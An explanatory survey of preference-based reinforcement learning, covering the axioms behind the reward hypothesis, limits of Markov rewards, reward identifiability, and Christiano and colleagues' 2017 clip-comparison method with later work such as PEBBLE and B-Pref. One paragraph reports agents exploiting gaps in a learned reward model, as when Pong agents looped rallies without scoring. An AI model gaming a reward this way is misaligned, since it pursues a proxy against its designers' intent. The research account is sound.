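The largest gap in the 2012 theory is the step from actions to policies. The algorithm learns which action is better in each state, without a guarantee that these local choices will produce a good policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open what conditions preferences between trajectories must satisfy for this approach to work, and how preferences between trajectories, states and actions constrain one another.

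In standard reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so an agent can pass information about later states back to earlier ones. Comparisons don't provide the numbers needed for this sum. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent equation for preferences, so they couldn't build a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that relies on the Bellman equation, and had to simulate each trajectory to its end.

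Yu (2026) answers part of the question in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. Yu's algorithm compares trajectories from a given time step onwards and credits each action according to how often the rest of its trajectory beats the others. When the environment and the policy's later choices are deterministic, this ranks the actions by their true values. When either involves chance, the ranking can be wrong. In one of Yu's examples, the first action always gives 0, and the second gives 1 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action beats the first in nine comparisons out of ten, so the algorithm moves the policy towards it, even though its average return is −1.1. These results assume that the comparisons reflect a hidden numerical return, so they don't extend to partial orders.

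The sign test in the cancer study has the same weakness. A treatment that gives slightly better results than the alternative in nine patients out of ten and kills the tenth would win nine comparisons and lose one, so the algorithm would store it as the better choice. Stochastic dominance would leave the two unranked, because the alternative offers a better chance of survival and the treatment offers a better chance of a very good result. The reward of −60 for a death was arbitrary, but it made a death count for more than a slightly larger tumour, whereas the sign test counts either as one loss.

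## When preferences can be written as a reward function

A suitable reward function could replace a judge's preferences without loss if those preferences already determine how bad a patient's death is relative to the benefit of a smaller tumour. Otherwise, any reward function adds a weighting that the judge never expressed.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true. They took four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of choice under uncertainty and added a fifth about time. The axioms show when a hidden reward exists, even if the environment supplies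 no reward signal and no algorithm trains a reward model.

### Four axioms about lotteries

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the judge compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For an agent, the outcomes are trajectories. Each policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so a judge who can rank lotteries can rank policies. Write $pP + (1-p)W$ for the lottery that leads to lottery $P$ with probability $p$ and to lottery $W$ otherwise. The axioms are:

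- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $P \succeq Q$ or $Q \succeq P$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $P \succeq Q$ and $Q \succeq W$, then $P \succeq W$.
- Independence: $P \succeq Q$ exactly when $pP + (1-p)W \succeq pQ + (1-p)W$, for every $W$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of the same alternative to both sides changes nothing.
- Continuity: if $P \succeq Q \succeq W$, some probability $p$ makes $pP + (1-p)W$ exactly as good as $Q$.

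The four axioms hold exactly when every trajectory has a utility $u(\tau)$ such that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs these utilities by finding lotteries that the judge considers exactly as good as a given trajectory. For example, a doctor might rank full recovery above partial recovery, and partial recovery above no improvement. We can set the utility of full recovery to 1 and that of no improvement to 0. By continuity, the doctor is indifferent between a guaranteed partial recovery and some lottery between full recovery and no improvement. If that lottery gives a 70% chance of full recovery, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7. The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so the preferences determine the utilities only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

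Incomparable outcomes violate completeness. A doctor who can't rank a small tumour with severe side effects against a large tumour with mild ones has no utility function, and giving both outcomes the same utility would wrongly treat the doctor as indifferent between them. Cycles violate transitivity, because no three numbers can make A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. An infinitely bad outcome violates continuity, because no gamble that includes it can reach the break-even point.

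### From whole trajectories to single steps

The theorem gives one number per trajectory, but reinforcement learning needs one per step. In a weak sense, a step reward always exists. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $t$ the next step, and define

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the trajectory, because all the intermediate terms cancel. But such a reward may depend on everything since the start of the episode. The usual kind, a Markov reward, depends only on the current step.

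Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, closes this gap. For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $P$ and $Q$,

$$\lambda\,(t \cdot P) + (1-\lambda)\,Q \;\sim\; \lambda\,(t \cdot Q) + (1-\lambda)\,P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the judge is indifferent, and $t \cdot P$ means that step $t$ comes first and then $P$. The case $\gamma(t) = 1$, which makes $\lambda$ one half, is the easiest to picture. Let $t$ be a stop at the charger, $P$ cleaning the kitchen and $Q$ cleaning the hall. One coin toss leads either to charging and then the kitchen, or straight to the hall. The other leads either to charging and then the hall, or straight to the kitchen. Both give the kitchen, the hall and the charging stop the same chances, and they differ only in which room has to wait.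 The axiom requires the judge not to mind. With $\gamma(t)$ below 1, the judge may mind, but only in that the difference between the two rooms shrinks by the factor $\gamma(t)$ after the stop.

The step reward follows in two lines. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

$$u(t \cdot P) - u(t \cdot Q) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(P) - u(Q)\big].$$

Let $Q$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step $t$ alone. Then

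$$u(t \cdot P) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(P).$$

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a judge's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result from a condition that is easier to check. The condition, which they call memorylessness, is that the ranking of what comes next must not depend on what came before. It yields the same equation, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, so a step can also increase the weight of later rewards. An undiscounted sum requires a stronger condition, additivity.

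### A wish that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a cleaning robot works in two rooms, A and B. Before each step, a coin toss determines which room it will be in, regardless of its past actions. In each room it can vacuum (action 1) or mop (action 2). The owner doesn't mind which action it takes, as long as it takes the same one in both rooms. Write $V(i,j)$ for the value of the policy that takes action $i$ in room A and action $j$ in room B. The owner wants a reward function that makes $V(1,1)$ and $V(2,2)$ both higher than $V(1,2)$ and $V(2,1)$.

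With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps have a total weight of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$. On average half of it falls on each room, so

$$V(i,j) = 5\,r(A,i) + 5\,r(B,j).$$

Adding up the two matching policies gives $5\,[r(A,1) + r(B,1) + r(A,2) + r(B,2)]$. The two mismatched policies add up to the same four terms, and therefore

$$V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1).$$

If both matching policies were better than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of the four rewards can achieve that. At best, the owner can make all four policies equally good.

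*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward can express the opposite preference, that the agent take different actions in the two states. Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help. The paper considered three ways of stating a task (a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies and a partial order on trajectories) and showed that each includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

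Some tasks can be written as a reward function only if the acceptable policies are allowed to have different values. Suppose the owner objects only to mopping both rooms. If the other three policies have equal values, then by the equation above the fourth has the same value too. But a reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping gives values of 10, 5, 5 and 0, which puts all three acceptable policies above the bad one.

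Abel and colleagues also describe a more trivial failure, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can give them different values, because they lead to the same behaviour. Bowling and colleagues reply that preferences should concern what happens, so a judge has no reason to prefer one such policy to the other either. That reply doesn't apply to the two rooms, where the policies produce visibly different behaviour.

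To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a harsh test, since people seldom want an arbitrary collection of policies. A designer can check a particular task with their algorithm, which finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The answer holds only for the environment checked, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

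### Rewards with a memory

The owner wants rooms A and B cleaned the same way. This preference satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if a trajectory has a utility of 1 when every action in it is the same and 0 otherwise. It breaks only the axiom about time, because the owner wants room B vacuumed if room A was vacuumed and mopped if room A was mopped.

A reward that also depends on the previous action is enough here. Suppose the robot receives 1 whenever it repeats its previous action. A matching policy earns this at every step after the first, for a value of $0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 9$. A mismatched policy earns it only when the coin keeps the robot in the same room, for a value of 4.5. If the state includes the previous action, this reward is Markov again. Other goals require a reward that depends on a longer history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially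 with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn a reward on arbitrary histories.

Reward machines and linear temporal logic are more compact ways to give a reward memory. Reward machines keep track of progress in a small number of internal states, while linear temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on sequences of events. Both can express an ordering of four policies in a two-state environment, given in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that Markov rewards can't. But when nothing happens by chance, temporal logic can only sort policies into good and bad, so it can't rank three of them.

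A method that compares whole trajectories could learn a utility for each trajectory without assuming the fifth axiom. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets up its theory this way, with a hidden reward on trajectories and policies that may use the whole history. The usual practice of writing a trajectory's value as a sum of step values does assume the axiom. An algorithm that fits such a sum to the owner's judgements about the two rooms will still produce a reward, but that reward won't describe what the owner wants.

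### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when a Markov reward exists, comparisons may not be enough to identify it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what an algorithm could learn from unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known reliability.

The main ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

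$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the doorway now adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the term for the starting state. If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison between full trajectories changes.

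How much remains undetermined depends on what the judge compares:

| The judge compares | Changes to the reward that no answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| fragments of any length, under Bradley–Terry | rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| full trajectories, under Bradley–Terry | potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| lotteries over full trajectories, without errors | the same, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |

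Comparisons between fragments reveal so much because they include the empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment shows that step's reward. Real queries rarely include an empty fragment. If both clips always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any answer. The constant is harmless when all episodes last equally long, but when the agent can end an episode early, the constant can determine whether stopping is worthwhile.

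An algorithm that needs only the best policy can tolerate far more. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward $R'$ has the same optimal policies as $R$ exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under $R$ and for no others. $\Psi(s)$ is then the value of state $s$ under the new reward. The condition allows a designer to raise the penalty for a bad action from 1 to 1,000, which would change many comparisons but leave the best policy as it was. In a fixed environment, every change in the table meets this condition, so none of them affects the best policy. The exception is a judge who compares definite trajectories and never errs. Returns of 3, 2 and 0 produce the same order as returns of 3, 1 and 0, but a coin toss between the best and the worst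 outcome, worth 1.5, is worse than the middle outcome in the first case and better in the second.

### When the environment changes

The remaining ambiguity can matter when an agent trains in one environment and works in another. Potential shaping is harmless if the discount factor stays the same, because it preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities. Transitions that can't be reached in training are a problem because the comparisons don't constrain their rewards. For example, comparisons made in a building without stairs don't constrain the reward for driving down stairs.

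Inferring a reward from an expert's policy is riskier. Suppose a robot that drives onto a rug gets across half the time and gets stuck half the time. The true rewards are 4 for getting across and 0 for getting stuck, an average of 2. Rewards of −8 for getting across and 12 for getting stuck also average 2. The expert's policy depends only on the average, so both pairs fit it equally well. If new wheels raise the chance of getting across to 90%, the true average rises to 3.6, but the wrong pair's average falls to −6.

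Judgements about which of two actions is better in the long run can be computed from the actions' long-run values. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward consistent with data of this kind can have any average in the new environment. Comparing trajectories avoids the problem, since a judge can see one robot get across and another get stuck. All these results assume unlimited data and a judge who behaves exactly as the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations.

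### Objections to the axioms

Psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it rationally. This defence works for a designer who thinks a goal through, but it is weaker for preference-based learning, where the judge's choices are the only evidence of the goal and irregularities in those choices end up in the reward.

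Independence fails when a goal includes a limit on an average. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, and a hospital could face the same situation. Suppose it wants the greatest average benefit, with an average toxicity of at most 5:

| Treatment | Benefit | Toxicity | Benefit, mixed half and half with W | Toxicity, mixed half and half with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
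| Q | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| W | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The hospital prefers P to Q because Q exceeds the limit. If half the patients receive W instead, both mixtures are within the limit and the one with Q is better, so the preference reverses. The usual defence of independence is to imagine that the coin has already landed. If it came up W, the choice between P and Q makes no difference, and if it didn't, the judge is back to choosing between them. But a hospital whose limit applies to all its patients together can reasonably reply that it has to consider what happens to the others. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems like this don't always fit their definition of a goal.

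Continuity fails for a doctor who regards death as infinitely bad. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without this axiom still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers compared in order, with later numbers used only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequential tasks. With one infinitely bad outcome, the list needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and an ordinary return. The paper's agent gives up a high reward whenever another route is safer, and pursues the reward when the routes are equally safe. This goal is coherent but extreme, since a doctor who held it would reject any treatment that added a one-in-a-billion risk of death, whatever its benefits. Two treatments rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the return would almost never affect the doctor's choice.

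Completeness has the fewest defenders. According to Drago and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned it, and Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that forcing a choice on people who can't make one violates their rationality. Without completeness, the remaining axioms give several utility functions instead of one, and the judge prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on all of them.

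### Several goals at once

Rewards with more than one number per step can also express more tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, such as those that treat both rooms alike, there is a Markov reward with several components that singles out that set. The result doesn't include an algorithm for finding this reward.

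Learning several rewards from comparisons is harder. In Drago and colleagues' 2026 model, a judge compares two trajectories and may answer "incomparable". The probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the trajectories' differences on the separate goals. With two goals, the answers determine the sum of the two rewards, but not which goal is which or how strongly the goals conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the answers equally well. For example, suppose one robot is 3 units better than another on speed, 3 worse on safety and equal on noise. The model gives the same probabilities if the first robot is instead about 1.7 better on both speed and safety and 3.5 worse on noise, because the differences sum to zero in both cases and have the same spread.

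The total reward over all goals is always identifiable, so an agent can still learn the best policy for equally weighted goals. For other weightings, the guarantees depend on the number of goals. With two goals, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones, though the method may miss some good policies. With three goals, policies for very unequal weights may fall short of the best trade-offs by a bounded amount. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal. Drago and colleagues suspect that this limit comes from having only four possible answers, and that no other model of the judge would remove it.

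## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips: Christiano and colleagues, 2017

Even when a reward function can represent a judge's preferences, someone has to make enough comparisons for an algorithm to estimate it. In the 2012 cancer study, a doctor would have had to make 60,000 comparisons in every round. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task and Atari-playing agents with 5,500 per game. They fitted a neural network, the reward model, to the comparisons and trained the agent on the network's output, so a few thousand comparisons could supply rewards for tens of millions of steps.

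The method trains a reward model instead of using a reward signal from the environment. It assumes that the judge's choices reflect a hidden reward.

### Three processes side by side

Three processes run at the same time, and none waits for the others:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
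2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

Because the reward model keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards in other research.

The clips last one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. Earlier experiments by Riad Akrour's group asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that group but used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quicker to judge.

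Two clips usually begin in different situations, so the written instructions told people to judge only what happened in each clip and to ignore, for example, how many lives an Atari player had left.

### Fitting the reward model

People who follow those instructions compare clips by the reward collected inside them, as the partial return model assumes. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted probability $\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ that a person prefers the first. Each clip's return in the formula is its total predicted reward, $\sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$.

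Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers in the database $\mathcal D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is $1 - \mu(1)$. Suppose the reward model gives the clips totals of 3 and 2, and so predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If they do, the loss is 0.31. If they choose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. A tie also moves the totals closer together.

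People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but under this formula errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the original formula gives a loss of about 10. The adjusted formula gives a loss of about 3, so a single mistake distorts the reward model less.

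The comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, so the method shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero. It also rescales them to a fixed spread. In the Atari games, this allowed the method to keep the learning settings that researchers normally use with the real scores.

Christiano and colleagues wanted the comparisons to be the agent's only guidance, so they also removed early endings from the tasks. An episode that stops when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens for the same reason.

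### Which clips to ask about, and when

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The agent's reward is the average of their normalised outputs. To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three networks' predictions differ most. If the networks give the first clip winning chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, the answer will correct at least one of them. The program skips a pair when all three predict 50%, because their predictions match even though the pair is a close call.

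Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would estimate how much each possible answer would improve the agent, but that would take a great deal of computation.

Labels arrive throughout training, at a falling rate. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels are for clips from an untrained policy, and the rate has halved by two million steps. The early labels give the agent something to learn from, and the later ones cover situations it couldn't reach at first.

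When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training rather than throughout it, the results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Asking for comparisons throughout training therefore protects against some reward hacking, if the odd behaviour is visible in a clip of one or two seconds.

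### Simulated robots

The researchers first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the outcome. Eight were robot tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. For each task, they compared training with 700 human labels, with 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and with the true reward itself. The synthetic labels came from a program that always picks the clip with more true reward.

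With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, though its progress was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, which guides the agent earlier.

Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as a synthetic label to equally useful. On the ant task, however, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

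This evidence is weaker for labels from people than for synthetic labels from a program. Each synthetic curve averages five runs, while each human curve is a single run, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the tasks.

The judges also had to follow a rule, which for the hopper was to prefer the robot that had moved further to the right and to consider height only if the two were roughly tied. The experiment therefore tested whether people can convey a goal someone else has stated, more than whether a reward model can capture what they themselves want. Taken literally, the rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose that anything within 3 cm counts as a tie, and that three hoppers move 10, 8 and 6 cm, each jumping higher than the one before. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on height, but the first beats the third on distance, so no reward function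 can reproduce all three choices.

### Atari games

In the seven Atari games, the researchers compared training on 5,500 human labels with training on synthetic labels and on the real score. One sentence in the paper lists the numbers of synthetic labels as 350, 700 and 1,400, as in the robot tasks, but the results refer to 3,300 and 5,500.

The method had more trouble on Atari games. With 3,300 synthetic labels, it matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it learned more slowly but eventually came near that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never caught up.

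Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The likely causes of this gap are labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels in a few stretches of training.

In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes in Enduro, and so rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

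### Backflips

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, and there the only test is to look at the result. The authors themselves taught three such behaviours:

| Behaviour | Labels | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| the hopper does one backflip after another, landing upright | 900 | under an hour |
| a two-legged "half-cheetah" runs on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| the Enduro car stays level with other cars | about 1,300 | not stated |

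The car stayed level with other cars for much of each episode, but it did so less reliably when the background changed. The strongest practical argument for the method is that nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. But all the labels for these behaviors came from people who had built the system and knew what they were looking for.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using synthetic labels. Selecting queries by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

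Clips worked much better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results in the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame watched. People needed a moment to understand any clip, and after that the time to judge it grew in proportion to its length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which that initial moment no longer took up most of the judging time.

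Another test fitted the reward model to scores instead of comparisons, using each clip's exact total reward as computed by a program. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. Neither method did consistently better in Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign. They had chosen comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

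### Getting more out of each label: PEBBLE

Early in training the agent moves at random, and comparing two clips of random twitching provides very little information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this by starting the agent with demonstrations from human experts. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, avoided demonstrations, which are often expensive to collect. Before anyone compares clips, their agent explores for 10,000 steps with an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

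PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The policy gradient algorithms of 2017 learn from fresh behaviour and then discard it. "Off-policy" algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which takes far less interaction. But each stored step includes the reward that the model predicted at the time, which is out of date after the next batch of labels. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes.

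In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, performed worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards greatly improved PEBBLE's performance, and the initial exploration improved it further.

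The authors then acted as judges themselves, teaching the hopper a backflip with 50 labels and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip took 900 labels, but the two counts are hard to compare because both papers show their backflips in videos without measuring how well they went. The two-legged walker is a more informative case. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas an agent trained with 200 human labels walked on both.

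### Simulated judges

Most of these numbers come from experiments in which a program compared the clips in place of a person. A simulated judge answers instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment ten times. They also know the reward behind its answers, which nobody knows for a real person, so they can measure how well the agent did.

The early simulated judges never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark whose judges err in five ways, one at a time:

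| Type of judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| noisy | follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the clip with more reward |
| mistaken | gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| short-sighted | counts each step 10% less than the step after it, so that the end of a clip matters most |
| skipping | refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| tying | calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

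Skipping comparisons and declaring ties did little harm, and on the four-legged walking task they worked better than perfect answers. Wrong answers often caused poor performance in both PEBBLE and the modernised 2017 method, even when they came from the noisy judge, whose errors have exactly the form the reward model assumes. Modelling the noise correctly doesn't restore the information it destroys, and the number of labels was limited.

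The benchmark also tested two design choices from the 2017 paper. Selecting queries by disagreement worked better than selecting them at random on the four-legged task. Making more queries early in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers to comparisons can sharply reduce success rates. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, a recent method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 2% of the time when 15% were wrong. Training on the true reward succeeded essentially always.

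Simulated judges are good for comparing algorithms under identical conditions and for isolating the effect of one kind of error. They can't test the assumption that people judge clips by the reward in them, which later research questions, because they are programmed to judge that way. They also can't reproduce the two Atari surprises of 2017, which were that people found Qbert clips harder to judge than others and gave credit for almost overtaking a car in Enduro.

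### Studies with real people

Later studies with human judges are mostly small. The most direct comparison of simulated and human labels is in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests one method with both on seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most individual scores barely changed, but the score on one walking dataset fell from 108 to 91. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which studies ratings instead of comparisons, also found only a small gap between its eight participants and a simulated judge. It warns, however, that methods developed only on simulated feedback may fail when they encounter real people's biases.

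In many other studies, the judges are experts or the authors. For *LEMUR* (2026), two of the authors gave 200 labels each, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. The method learned a set of policies that included a compromise between these preferences. The paper describes this as a feasibility test that doesn't measure how non-experts behave. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten reinforcement learning practitioners compared groups of behaviours instead of pairs. With 21 minutes of work for either method, comparing groups led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions, which is too few to rule out chance.

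Cao and colleagues recruited five volunteers, who gave 400 labels for a window-opening task. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers were not relying only on what they saw the robot do.

These results suggest that simulated judges predict average performance fairly well but can be far off on a particular task. The studies are too small to show which tasks those will be.

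### Are hundreds of labels too many?

Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, calls the requirements of these methods unrealistic. By Akrour's count, methods that use deep neural networks need at least 500 judgements per task, orders of magnitude more than older methods that used simpler models and generated each query deliberately. Akrour wants to train agents that advise farmers on planting, watering and fertilising. The right trade-off between yield and cost depends on the farmer, so an agent could not learn one farmer's preferences from the pooled answers of many. Christiano and colleagues could divide thousands of labels among contractors because everyone agreed on what a good game of Pong was.

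Christiano and colleagues had already answered the objection about cost. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 of work at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns.

That holds where anyone can judge a clip after reading a paragraph of instructions. It is less convincing for medicine or farming, where the judge's time is expensive and nobody can take in a season's worth of decisions in four seconds. Time per judgement matters as much as the number of judgements. The two judges in *LEMUR* each finished 200 labels in under half an hour, which is reasonable to ask of one person, but they were watching a simulated cheetah run, and harder judgements would probably take longer.

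Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of labels needed. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward, which can be handwritten, written by a language model, or learned from demonstrations, and use comparisons only to learn a correction to it. When they cut the simulated labels on robot-arm tasks from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while their method stayed above 85% with a handwritten or language-model reward. The method can work even when the starting reward is quite wrong. With the reward's sign reversed, the agent still reached 100% success because the learned correction inverted it. The drawback is that someone usually has to write a reward again, although comparisons can correct it.

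In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn a model of its environment and plan with it. The agent favours plans that have a high predicted reward or lead to situations it is unsure about, and it chooses its queries in a similar way. On ten robot-arm tasks, its success rate averaged over training was 76%, against 61 to 63% for three other methods. Without the new way of choosing queries, the rate dropped to 69%. The label budgets ranged from 500 to 10,000 simulated labels per task, as in earlier work, so UBP2 mainly reduces how much the agent has to interact with the environment. On the hardest task, using a hammer, the average success rate was 30% with the full 10,000 labels.

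People can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people attach reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to 350 comparisons of a driving robot's behavior. The robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. However, the learned reward was added to an ordinary environment reward, so the result doesn't show that 350 labels alone could have defined the task.

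Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, identify which aspects of a task a person's earlier teaching left unclear. They then aim their queries at those aspects and tell the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, this beat standard query selection by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. *CRED* (2026), which also designs its queries, asked each of its 25 participants only six questions per task.

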